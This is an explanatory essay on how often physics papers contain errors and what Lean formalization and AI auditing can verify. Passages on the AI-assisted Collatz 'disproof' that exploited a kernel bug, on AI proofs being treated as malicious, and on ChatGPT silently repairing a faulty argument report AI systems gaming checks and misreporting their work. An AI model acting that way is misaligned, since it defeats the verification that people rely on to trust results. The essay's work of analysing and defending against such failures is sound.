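Published corrections are individually more reliable, because the authors have usually agreed that something was wrong, but counting them greatly underestimates the number of errors. Even typos mostly go uncorrected. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* found about 10,000 obvious mistakes in the journals' citations to one another, roughly one in 300, and estimated the full error rate at a few percent.

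More serious errors can go uncorrected in print for other reasons. Around 2005, the mathematician Stephen Parrott sent *Physical Review D* a criticism of a paper by Fritz Rohrlich on the motion of charged particles. Rohrlich had claimed that an equation never makes a particle accelerate before a force acts on it, and Parrott showed that it can. Parrott recounts in *Comment on Phys. Rev. D 60 084017 "Classical self-force" by F. Rohrlich* that Rohrlich told the journal the criticism was correct but "no longer of physical interest". An anonymous referee also thought the subject lacked physical interest, and the journal rejected the comment. A count of errata would therefore miss this error, even though Rohrlich had conceded it. Parrott estimated that between a third and a half of the papers in this specialty contain serious errors, but that is one frustrated critic's impression.

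Counts of corrections also depend on how hard people look for errors. The frequent errata in the multi-Higgs specialty, for example, may mean that its authors are careless or unusually conscientious.

### Which method finds which error

| Method | Typo | Repairable gap | False but harmless statement | False result that others rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Only in the part formalized | Nearly always | Nearly always | If the fault is mathematical |
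| AI audit | Often, with false alarms | Often, with false alarms | Often, with false alarms | Often, but may not recognize its importance |
| Later use by physicists | When someone redoes the calculation | Seldom, since the conclusion works | Seldom | Usually, sometimes after decades |

The first row assumes that someone has written the formal statement correctly, but the 2006 mistake can be repeated in Lean. *AxQM* (2026) found a case in a published set of formal problems on quantum information. Schematically, the statement was that for every m there is a K such that f(m) ≤ K/m. Because K comes after m, it can depend on m, and K = m·f(m) always works. The statement is therefore true of any function f, and Lean would accept a proof of it even though it puts no limit on f. Putting K first would have made it a real bound. The same swap of "there is" and "for every" ruined the 2006 theorem.

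AI auditors have more trouble noticing what is missing from a paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. The 2006 error was partly an omission too, since the paper never gave the single lower bound that its conclusion needed. But detection is improving quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, which used a test built from errors in policy research, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report that the share of errors caught by the best model rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months.

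This evidence suggests that repairable gaps are common in mathematical physics papers, perhaps in most of them. False main theorems must be much rarer. A few percent is a reasonable guess, because the audits of mathematics papers flagged between 4% and 14%, and those figures include false alarms and errors that leave the theorem true. Even a rate of 1% would mean a hundred false main theorems in every 10,000 such papers, so Tooby-Smith could be right that there are many, although most papers' main theorems are true.

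A random sample would give a much better answer. Researchers could draw 200 theoretical papers that state an exact result, formalize the main claim of each, and publish every outcome, whether or not they find an error. If ten of the claims turned out to be false, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 2.4% to 9%.

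## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

When physicists write that Lean has checked a result, readers could take them to mean that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, that it means the same as the statement in the paper, or that the argument printed in the paper is correct. Lean's kernel establishes only the first. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

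A theorem can pass a machine check even if its published proof has a gap, as the 2006 theorem illustrates. If someone had asked for a Lean proof of only the strong and weak cases, where the theorem's conclusion is true, a competent mathematician or AI system would have supplied the missing compactness argument. The kernel would have accepted the proof, and people might not have noticed the gap in the published reasoning. Nobody could repair the proof in the marginal case, because the conclusion is false there.

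The Xena post of 12 November 2026 lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem because "it was checked in Lean". They are aimed mainly at AI-generated code but are just as useful for the Bath code, which people wrote.

### Does the Lean statement match the informal one?

Xena's example is a line of code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement does not have to be true to be well formed.

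That mistake does little harm, since nobody will be able to prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Subtraction is a common source of them. There are no negative natural numbers, but Lean needs every subtraction to have a result, so on natural numbers it replaces anything below zero with zero. In Lean, 3 − 5 = 0. Now consider this theorem about a bank account:

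```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - payment := Nat.zero_le _
```

In English, the theorem seems to mean that no payment, however large, can overdraw the account. Lean accepts the proof, but it has checked only that no natural number is less than zero. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, makes the statement false, because 3 − 5 is then −2. The kernel cannot detect that the theorem's name implies more than the theorem proves.

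Division has a similar trap. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 = 0. The quartic part of the potential in the Bath code begins with 1/2 times λ₁ times the fourth power of the length of Φ₁. Because λ₁ is a real number, Lean treats the 1 and the 2 beside it as real numbers too. Someone checking the code has to know this to rule out natural-number division, which would make the whole term zero.

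The code must also define the length of a doublet correctly. Mathlib has two standard ways to write a pair of complex numbers (a, b). One, called EuclideanSpace, gives the pair its usual length, √(|a|² + |b|²), while the other uses the larger of |a| and |b|. Tooby-Smith uses EuclideanSpace. With the other definition, the doublet (1, 1) would have length 1 instead of √2, and the code would describe a different potential from the one physicists mean.

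Some mistakes of this kind would be caught anyway, because the library proves many facts about each definition. With the wrong length, the doublets Φ₁ = Φ₂ = (1, 1) would give K₀ = 1 + 1 = 2, while their inner product gives K₁ = 4. These values violate the inequality K₁² + K₂² + K₃² ≤ K₀², so its proof would fail. The *Documentation Verification Report* lists two definitions and more than twenty theorems in the Physlib file on these quantities.

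Xena relies on the same sort of evidence in a much larger case. In 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Stating the theorem in Lean takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This evidence is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since a wrong definition would probably have made the formal statement false. It is weaker for a new result in physics, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

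In about 38 of 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline result in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The Bath code also leaves out Theorem 1, but what it does state matches the text. The definitions of the potential and its parameters agree term by term with the formulas printed beside them.

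### Does it compile, and does it prove that statement?

Compiling the code is usually routine, but it can be hard for the largest projects. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines exhausted the author's computer. The code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent the author. Physlib is far smaller. The instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, are to copy the repository and run two commands. The first downloads precompiled files, and a skeptical referee can skip it and wait longer while Lean builds everything from the source.

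The third question, as quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, is "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" *The Footprint Moved* applied all four questions to the site's own Lean files. Code can compile and still fail this test if its author left a placeholder in a proof or added the desired conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which exposes both problems.

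Other tricks do not show up in that list. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefines the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under the new definition because 1 × 0 = 0. The proof uses no extra axiom and no bug in the kernel, and Lean still printed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

A tool called comparator guards against this. According to Reservoir, the user supplies a "challenge" file, a "solution" file, the names of the theorems to compare and a list of permitted axioms. A referee can write or read the challenge file, which contains only the statement, and use comparator to check that the solution proves exactly that statement.

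How much of this is necessary depends on who wrote the code. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends comparator whenever a proof may be malicious. The Bath code is honest in this sense, so compiling it and listing the axioms should be enough.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

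The last question is whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. This seemed unlikely until July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number N eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and replacing it with 3N + 1 when it is odd. Kumar's code contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

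*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested data types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a programmer can define a tree as a node that holds a list of trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary type for such definitions. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

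Nanoda did check that position, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying the type name in expressions that extract one field from a record. Kumar's code put such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, so each checker missed what the other would have caught. The nanoda developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

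On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. An hour later, the Lean developers pushed a fix that makes the kernel check those parameters, and released a corrected version the same day. In the release note, they warn that the bug worked even against comparator and advise anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

An author was very unlikely to trigger this bug by accident. To reach it, a program had to send a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally processes what people write, which would have caught the invalid expression. The Bath code consists of ordinary definitions and lemmas, and readers can check its counterexample by hand.

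In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, described a different flaw, outside the kernel. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string of text. By its logical definition, the function should return an empty string when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof could use both answers to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from there prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

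This worked only because the proof used a command that lets Lean run compiled code and trust the result. The command adds an axiom to the list of those the theorem depends on, so a reader who checked the list would have seen it. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and resolved the rest of the disagreement within five days.

### Is Lean itself reliable?

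A proof assistant could have a flaw in its logic or in the program that implements it. Hales, in his October 2026 post, is reassuring about the logic. Lean is based on type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory as the foundation of their subject. He cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a type theory close to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation needs the extra assumption that certain enormous infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist.

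Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic can prove a statement in second-order arithmetic exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can prove it. Second-order arithmetic is a language that can express a great deal about whole numbers and, with some encoding, real numbers. It can express the claim that a polynomial potential has a lower bound, so for claims like this, a physicist who trusts that version of set theory has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic.

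The Collatz bug was in the program. To catch such bugs, the Lean developers check each proof with several kernels written by different people, assuming that these are unlikely to share a bug. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, criticised this approach in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 30 July 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down. He would rather have a smaller kernel. Isabelle's developers derive complicated data types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a false theorem.

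Paulson's first objection was soon out of date. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Selsam found these mistakes by deliberately searching for them, not in proofs that anyone had relied on, but they show that a second checker can help. Paulson's second objection is stronger, because the Collatz bug was in the kind of machinery that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel. The independence of the checkers also matters more than their number. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code.

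By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, and one command could run them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of the four, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. This assurance is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. But a wrong proof would have to exploit a bug in the official kernel, and Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

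A correct algorithm can still give wrong results if the compiler that turns it into machine code has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. In November, Lean users used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura warns that rechecking with external kernels does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. But con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so size should not be a problem for a project like the Bath one.

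### A correct theorem with the wrong proof beside it

Code can pass all four of Xena's tests even though the proof printed in the paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. They wanted to prove that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a proof based on the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, and rightly so, but it was a proof of the same theorem by a different argument. An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it will tend to repair errors in the original without necessarily reporting them.

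Their main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and whose velocity becomes unbounded in finite time, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. An external force drives the fluid. The abstract does not mention this force, but the formal statement has to include it, because without it a fluid at rest would stay at rest.

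OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found that they differ. One step solves the equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional square with periodic boundaries, where N is a derivative along a fixed slanted direction. The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of φ in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest result in the Lean code requires the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

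The written version of this step appears to be correct. Split F into waves, each with a frequency k.

- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most a constant times |k|^−(m+4).
- Solving the equation can enlarge that wave by a factor of about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m.

Together, these factors leave |k|^−3. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency close to r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r^−3 = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof sums a series with exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs one more derivative. It proves a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough for the final theorem.

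The other, larger mismatch concerns a bound on how the difference in pressure between two solutions acts near the edge of a large region. The written bound depends on one measure of how much the two velocities differ there. The Lean bound also depends on the gradient of that difference, because its proof uses other inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment, while the written one allows exceptions at a negligible set of times.

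Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Their conclusion that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other seems right. It is unclear whether OpenAI promised to formalize the written proof as well as the theorem. Its repository offers formalizations of "the results presented" in the paper, which could include Lean code that proves the same theorem in a different way.

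### How much does the impossibility result matter?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation, p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0, has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This statement makes sense only if such an n exists. For the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution.

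A Lean translation can compile anyway. Mathlib's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the identity holds. A faithful translator would have to notice that n does not exist. Doing this for every such equation is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to even harder problems.

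The result has limited bearing on practice. It rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but human referees cannot meet that standard either. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, despite the halting problem, and authors can usually show that the objects they define exist. If a translator cannot tell whether an object exists, it can add "assume that such an n exists" to the Lean statement, where readers can see it. The result is more useful as a warning about default values, because the 0 for an empty set can mislead readers in the same way as 3 − 5 = 0 but is harder to spot.

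A Meta project provides better evidence that unfaithful translation is a practical problem. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized. Bastounis and colleagues quote a critic, Jack McCarthy, who said he could not find any formalized statement in that book without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

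### What must a referee still read?

If a journal had sent the Bath preprint and its code to a referee, the referee could have skipped every proof in the code once a current version of Lean and at least one independent kernel had accepted it. Those proofs include the algebra behind the corrected stability condition.

The referee needs to check the definitions of the doublets, the parameters, the potential, stability and the counterexample carefully. They come to about fifty lines, and an error in any of them could make the result meaningless. The vector ξ and the table η are also definitions, with many signs and fractions, but they need less checking. A lemma in the code establishes that the potential equals Σ ξ_μ K_μ + Σ η_μν K_μ K_ν for all field values, and only one choice of ξ and symmetric η makes that true. The referee can therefore rule out a typing mistake in either by reading the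 lemma's statement.

| Part of the Bath work | What the referee has to do |
|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Run the checkers |
| Basic definitions and the counterexample | Read every line |
| ξ and η | Read the lemma that links them to the potential |
| Formal version of condition C | Compare it with the 2006 paper |
| Step from condition C to Theorem 1 | Check it by hand |
| Effect on later physics | Judge it as in any other paper |

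Once Lean has confirmed the conclusion, whether the referee should also check the printed argument depends on how readers will use the result. Someone who only wants to know whether a potential is stable can rely on the theorem. But anyone extending the result to three doublets will probably start from the printed argument, and a mistake there could lead to a false theorem about the new model.

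## How much of physics can be written in a proof assistant?

The 2006 theorem suited Lean well because it is about a polynomial and Mathlib already contained the mathematics behind it. Much of physics is harder to write in Lean, and people who try have to choose a starting point. Some enter a formula physicists already use as a definition and prove its consequences. Others write down axioms for a whole theory and prove that an example satisfies them.

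### Starting from a working formula

Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate the first approach with kinetic energy. They define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. They then define its kinetic energy as ½mv² and prove in a few lines that this is never negative. The code does not derive ½mv² from deeper principles. Lean accepts any real number as the velocity, so the theorem covers particles that move faster than light. Even at half the speed of light, the correct kinetic energy is about 24% higher than ½mv². Krippendorf and colleagues want authors to document such limits next to the definition.

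Physlib mostly works this way. In his November slides, Tooby-Smith lists "Allow any starting point" as one of the principles and adds that contributors may also use axioms. Someone can define the potential of the two-Higgs-doublet model and leave the construction of quantum field theory to others.

By November, the library had 154,125 lines of Lean, spread very unevenly:

| Area | Lines of Lean |
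|---|---|
| Relativity | 27,545 |
| Quantum field theory | 20,162 |
| Particles | 19,104 |
| Quantum mechanics | 13,057 |
| Classical mechanics | 11,784 |
| Electromagnetism | 9,442 |
| Condensed matter | 1,003 |
| Thermodynamics | 432 |
| Optics | 48 |

The top three areas make up 43% of the code. Condensed matter, probably the largest field of physics by number of researchers, makes up less than 1%. The imbalance probably has more to do with who has contributed than with what Lean can express, since the library began in high energy physics. Other groups have used theorem provers to verify models of optical systems, so optics can be formalized too.

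Tooby-Smith argues that without a shared library, quick, one-off formalizations leave people with incompatible code. Physlib therefore has a companion library, PhyslibAlpha, which accepts contributions after a lighter review. He thinks physics should have one main library. In *Formalization of QFT*, Michael Douglas and three coauthors doubt that a single library can keep up, and compare the idea to having the *Annals of Mathematics* as the only refereed journal. They would consider several specialized libraries with shared definitions. Either plan could work, but somebody has to maintain the shared definitions. Two projects that put the factor of 2π in different places in the Fourier transform cannot exchange theorems until someone proves how their definitions are related.

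### A quantum field from axioms

Douglas took the second approach with Sarah Hoback, Anna Mei and Ron Nissim. In March 2026, they presented a Lean proof that the simplest quantum field theory in four dimensions, the free scalar field, exists. This theory describes particles that have mass but no spin and never interact.

The proof uses a standard trick for making the path integral manageable. If time is treated as an imaginary number, each contribution e^(iS/ħ) becomes e^(−S/ħ), which for this theory is a positive number and can serve as a probability weight. The theory then becomes a probability distribution over field configurations in a four-dimensional space where time is just another direction. James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe listed five axioms that such a distribution should satisfy:

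- **Analyticity.** The function that generates all the averages of the field has a convergent power series.
- **Regularity.** That function does not grow too fast.
- **Euclidean invariance.** Shifting, rotating or reflecting the space changes nothing.
- **Reflection positivity.** A certain average involving the field and its mirror image in time is never negative. This rules out negative probabilities once time is real again.
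- **Ergodicity.** An average over a very long time equals an average over the distribution, which ensures that there is only one vacuum.

The Osterwalder–Schrader reconstruction theorem recovers an ordinary quantum theory from axioms of this kind. The Lean proof does not include the theorem, and Douglas and his coauthors name it as a next step.

They chose the Glimm–Jaffe axioms partly because Mathlib covered probability well but did not yet have enough about operators on spaces of quantum states, which other definitions of a quantum field need. Their first version assumed three known theorems without proof. They and other Lean users later proved two of these and removed the need for the third, so the result now depends only on Lean and Mathlib.

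Several of the team's early definitions were wrong. The most instructive error was in the covariance, which measures how strongly the values of the field at two points vary together. Physicists write it as an integral over all momenta, and the team copied that formula. Nissim, a mathematician who joined later, noticed that the integral converges only because its positive and negative parts cancel. Mathlib gives such an integral the value zero. With zero covariance, the field would be zero everywhere and would still satisfy all five axioms, so Lean could have accepted a complete proof about this trivial field. The team replaced the integral with an equivalent formula that avoids the problem.

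### Woit's objection

In his blog post on the project, Peter Woit objected to its definition of a quantum field but did not dispute the proof, which he thought covered a result mathematicians had understood long ago. He wrote that requiring a probability distribution is a straitjacket that fits only real scalar fields. The known examples with interactions have two or three spacetime dimensions, and there are proofs that in four or more "you can only get free field theory". He thought that progress needed a new definition, and that formalizing the old one would train graduate students in a program that had stalled forty years earlier.

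Arnold Neumaier replied in the comments that the four-dimensional proofs are narrower than Woit implied. They show that an interacting scalar field does not emerge from theories on finer and finer grids, but nobody has shown that a quantum field has to arise that way. Neumaier is right about this, and Woit declined to discuss it further.

Woit had more support on the probability requirement. Erhard Seiler, who wrote a 1982 monograph on gauge theories, agreed that it has no physical justification and that it excludes some theories physicists care about, such as those for matter with a nonzero net density of particles. The requirement is less restrictive than Woit suggested, though. Douglas and his coauthors point out that pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no matter particles, also leads to positive weights.

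Other commenters defended the project on practical grounds. One, signing as A.J., thought the team deserved praise for a verified proof of Minlos's theorem, a tool for building probability distributions on infinite-dimensional spaces, whatever one thinks of the axioms. When a reader asked why physicists should care about axioms at all, John Baez replied that without an exact definition of the theory of the strong nuclear force, nobody can be sure when an approximation to it is good.

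A well-understood theorem was a sensible choice for testing whether Lean could handle this kind of physics. Woit's criticism is fair if anyone treats these axioms as the foundation for all of quantum field theory. He and Neumaier also agreed that formalization does nothing to clarify the important ideas for human readers, but the trouble with the covariance suggests that it can at least clarify the definitions.

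### Assumptions a reviewer can list

Axioms for quantum fields are of little use for the Seiberg–Witten solution, because nobody can derive it from them. Douglas instead turns the physicists' reasoning into a list of explicit assumptions and has Lean check what follows. One reason is that AI systems now write physics derivations, and he thinks their typical mistake is to present an unphysical assumption as if they had derived it.

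The theory has many possible vacuum states, each labeled by a complex number u. For each state, the solution gives the strength of the force at low energy as another complex number, τ(u). Douglas lists eight physical postulates, H0 to H7. One requires the imaginary part of τ to be positive, because otherwise the theory would contain states with negative probability. Another identifies each singular point, where the low-energy description breaks down, with a charged particle becoming massless. A third allows physicists to exchange electric and magnetic charges without changing the physics.

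The theorems treat these postulates as hypotheses, not as Lean axioms. Each theorem has the form "if these postulates hold, then τ must be this function". Douglas uses Lean's axiom command only for mathematics that Mathlib lacks. In the simplest case, with gauge group SU(2), that means five classical facts about special functions and related geometry. A reviewer therefore has to run Lean's command for listing axioms to see the unproved mathematics, and read the theorem's statement to see the physical assumptions, which the command does not list.

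For SU(2), Lean checks that the postulates determine τ completely, apart from the freedom to exchange charges. The argument uses a classical function λ that takes every complex value except 0 and 1. The postulates lead to

λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²)

where Λ sets the energy scale. The right-hand side equals 1 at u = Λ², is infinite at u = −Λ² and approaches 0 as u grows. So τ is singular at exactly two finite points, as Seiberg and Witten had argued. A different formula, 4Λ⁴/(u + Λ²)², meets all the conditions but one. It also equals 1 at u = −3Λ², which would add a singularity that the physics does not allow. This shows that the proof really needs the condition that the formula violates. For larger gauge groups, the code still rests on one big unproved axiom.

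Lean gives no warning when an assumption is true of everything, and Douglas found several such assumptions in his early drafts. One concerned a function F(a) whose second derivative is τ. It required F to equal some known terms plus a correction c₁(a)Λ⁴ and smaller corrections. Any F satisfies this, because c₁ can be whatever is left over, divided by Λ⁴. The quantum information problem in which K could depend on m had the same defect. The corrected postulate for F also specifies how c₁ changes when a is rescaled, which forces c₁ to be a constant divided by a².

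Numerical checks help, but they can miss such problems. One set of proposed axioms passed 62 numerical tests at 40-digit precision before an AI model reviewing them found three gaps in the statements.

The list shows a reviewer exactly which postulates they have to believe to accept the result, but not whether those postulates are true. A skeptic can reply by naming the postulate they reject.

### Is it really Yang–Mills theory?

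Yang–Mills theory has an exact definition on a grid of points, and formalizing it is ordinary mathematics. In May 2026, a project called *lgt* completed a Lean proof that the grid version has a mass gap when the interaction is strong. Roughly, this means its lightest particle has a mass above zero. But to recover continuous space, physicists have to shrink the grid spacing while weakening the interaction on the grid, and the proof does not cover weak interactions.

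OpenAI's announcement in late October concerned the continuous theory. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), describes a result about the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and about completions of the Standard Model. Pure Yang–Mills theory is a subproblem. A committee of five, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross and including Douglas and Jaffe, withheld the proof while checking it. 4 gravitons reports that this annoyed many people, including an advisory group on mathematics and AI that wanted the proof released immediately. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the first part appeared on GitHub on 10 November, with a piece still missing.

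The committee spent much of its time on the formal statement of the theorem. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November, they explained that this mattered because the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory is settled. Douglas and colleagues also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which it builds. The same day, they released the rest of OpenAI's material, including its remaining claims, marked as unassessed.

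General axioms for quantum fields cannot identify a particular theory, because many different theories satisfy them. The free field from March satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms and has a mass gap, so a theorem stating only that some four-dimensional quantum field theory has a mass gap would be true but have nothing to do with nuclear forces. The official description of the Millennium Prize problem, by Jaffe and Witten, adds conditions that tie the theory to Yang and Mills's equations. For example, the theory must agree at short distances with the approximate calculations that physicists already trust. But in his March comment on Woit's blog, Seiler complained that this description fails to mention that the usual axioms are not fully appropriate for gauge theories. A referee therefore cannot simply look up the correct formal statement and compare.

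Proving existence is also only the first step of the prize problem, as 4 gravitons points out. The second is to prove that the continuous theory has a mass gap. In March, Woit had seen no evidence that fifty years of work on the two steps was making progress, but he was too pessimistic about the first step.

### Which kinds of paper can Lean check?

Most physics papers are not about whether a theory exists. Lean can check more of a paper when more of its conclusion follows from stated assumptions.

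| Kind of paper | What Lean can check | What physicists must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact theorem | The whole argument | Whether the definitions fit the physics |
| Perturbative calculation | The algebra and the conventions | Whether the first few terms are enough |
| Numerical simulation | Error bounds for the method, sometimes the program | The inputs and the statistical errors |
| Data analysis | The statistical formulas | Which data to include |
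| Experiment | The derivation of the expected signal | The apparatus and other possible causes |

Perturbative calculations, which expand an answer in powers of the interaction strength, look like an easy target because each term is mostly algebra. In 2024, Tooby-Smith proposed to store the result of a calculation as a theorem and the calculation itself as its proof. But Douglas and his coauthors found long algebraic calculations surprisingly hard to formalize. They suggest letting a computer algebra program do the work and giving Lean a certificate, meaning extra information that makes the answer easy to check. An identity from Douglas's July paper shows how this could work:

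(x² − ¾)² − (x + ¾) = (x + ½)³(x − 3/2)

Finding the right-hand side takes some effort, but checking it only requires multiplying out, which Lean does with one command.

Lean could be more useful for checking that the parts of a calculation fit together. Douglas and his coauthors give the example of a wrong sign in the predicted magnetism of the muon, which physicists corrected in 2001, long before Fodor's calculation. Masashi Hayakawa and Toichiro Kinoshita traced their version of the error to a computer algebra program, which did the algebra correctly but used a sign convention that did not suit the geometry of spacetime. In Lean, the convention would be part of a definition, and a proof that mixed two conventions would normally fail. Douglas and his coauthors deliberately used two conventions for the Fourier transform in their project and relied on Lean to catch any confusion between them.

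Lean can prove an upper limit on the error of a numerical method. For example, a proof can guarantee that the trapezoidal rule with 100 steps gives the area under one arch of a sine curve to within 0.0003. That guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so someone would have to account separately for the rounding in an ordinary program. Simulations of the strong force also depend on random sampling, and a proof about the method cannot show that a particular run was long enough.

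When a physics paper rests on data and experiments, the main questions lie outside the mathematics, which can leave little for a proof assistant to do. One example is a disputed paper in *Science*, in which a team led by Charlie Marcus at the University of Copenhagen reported that electrical signals it had measured in tiny wires were consistent with Majorana quasiparticles. These collective states of electrons could be useful in quantum computers because they should resist noise. Two other physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, questioned the data, and in 2021 the journal attached a warning to the paper. It lifted the warning in 2025, when the team issued a 20-page correction to the supplementary material, as Scientific American's *Controversial Quantum-Computing Paper Gets a Hefty Correction* reported.

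The dispute was mainly about data selection. The paper included data from four devices, while an independent panel examined data from 60. The panel found no misconduct and thought the main conclusions held, but it criticized the team for not conveying how much the results varied. Frolov and Mourik also objected to the range of low conductivities the team had chosen to study. They argued that the full range was much wider and that the telltale signals appeared in only part of it. Marcus replied that the team had chosen the range to avoid noise, before looking for signals. The panel agreed that the choice made physical sense but thought including all the voltages would have given a more faithful picture.

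Lean could have checked a derivation showing that Majorana quasiparticles produce such signals, but nobody was disputing one. Lean would not have shown that the signals imply Majorana quasiparticles, because more ordinary states can produce similar signals. Frolov and Mourik knew this from working on an earlier Majorana paper in *Science* that lost its appeal for that reason.

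## Can AI make the checking routine?

An AI system can check a physics paper in two ways. It can translate the paper into Lean (autoformalization) so that Lean's kernel can check the proofs, or it can read the paper as a referee would and report suspected errors. Autoformalization became fast and fairly cheap during 2026, at least for results that are exact mathematical statements. AI referees can read any kind of paper, but someone then has to check which of their objections are right.

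### What each method can get wrong

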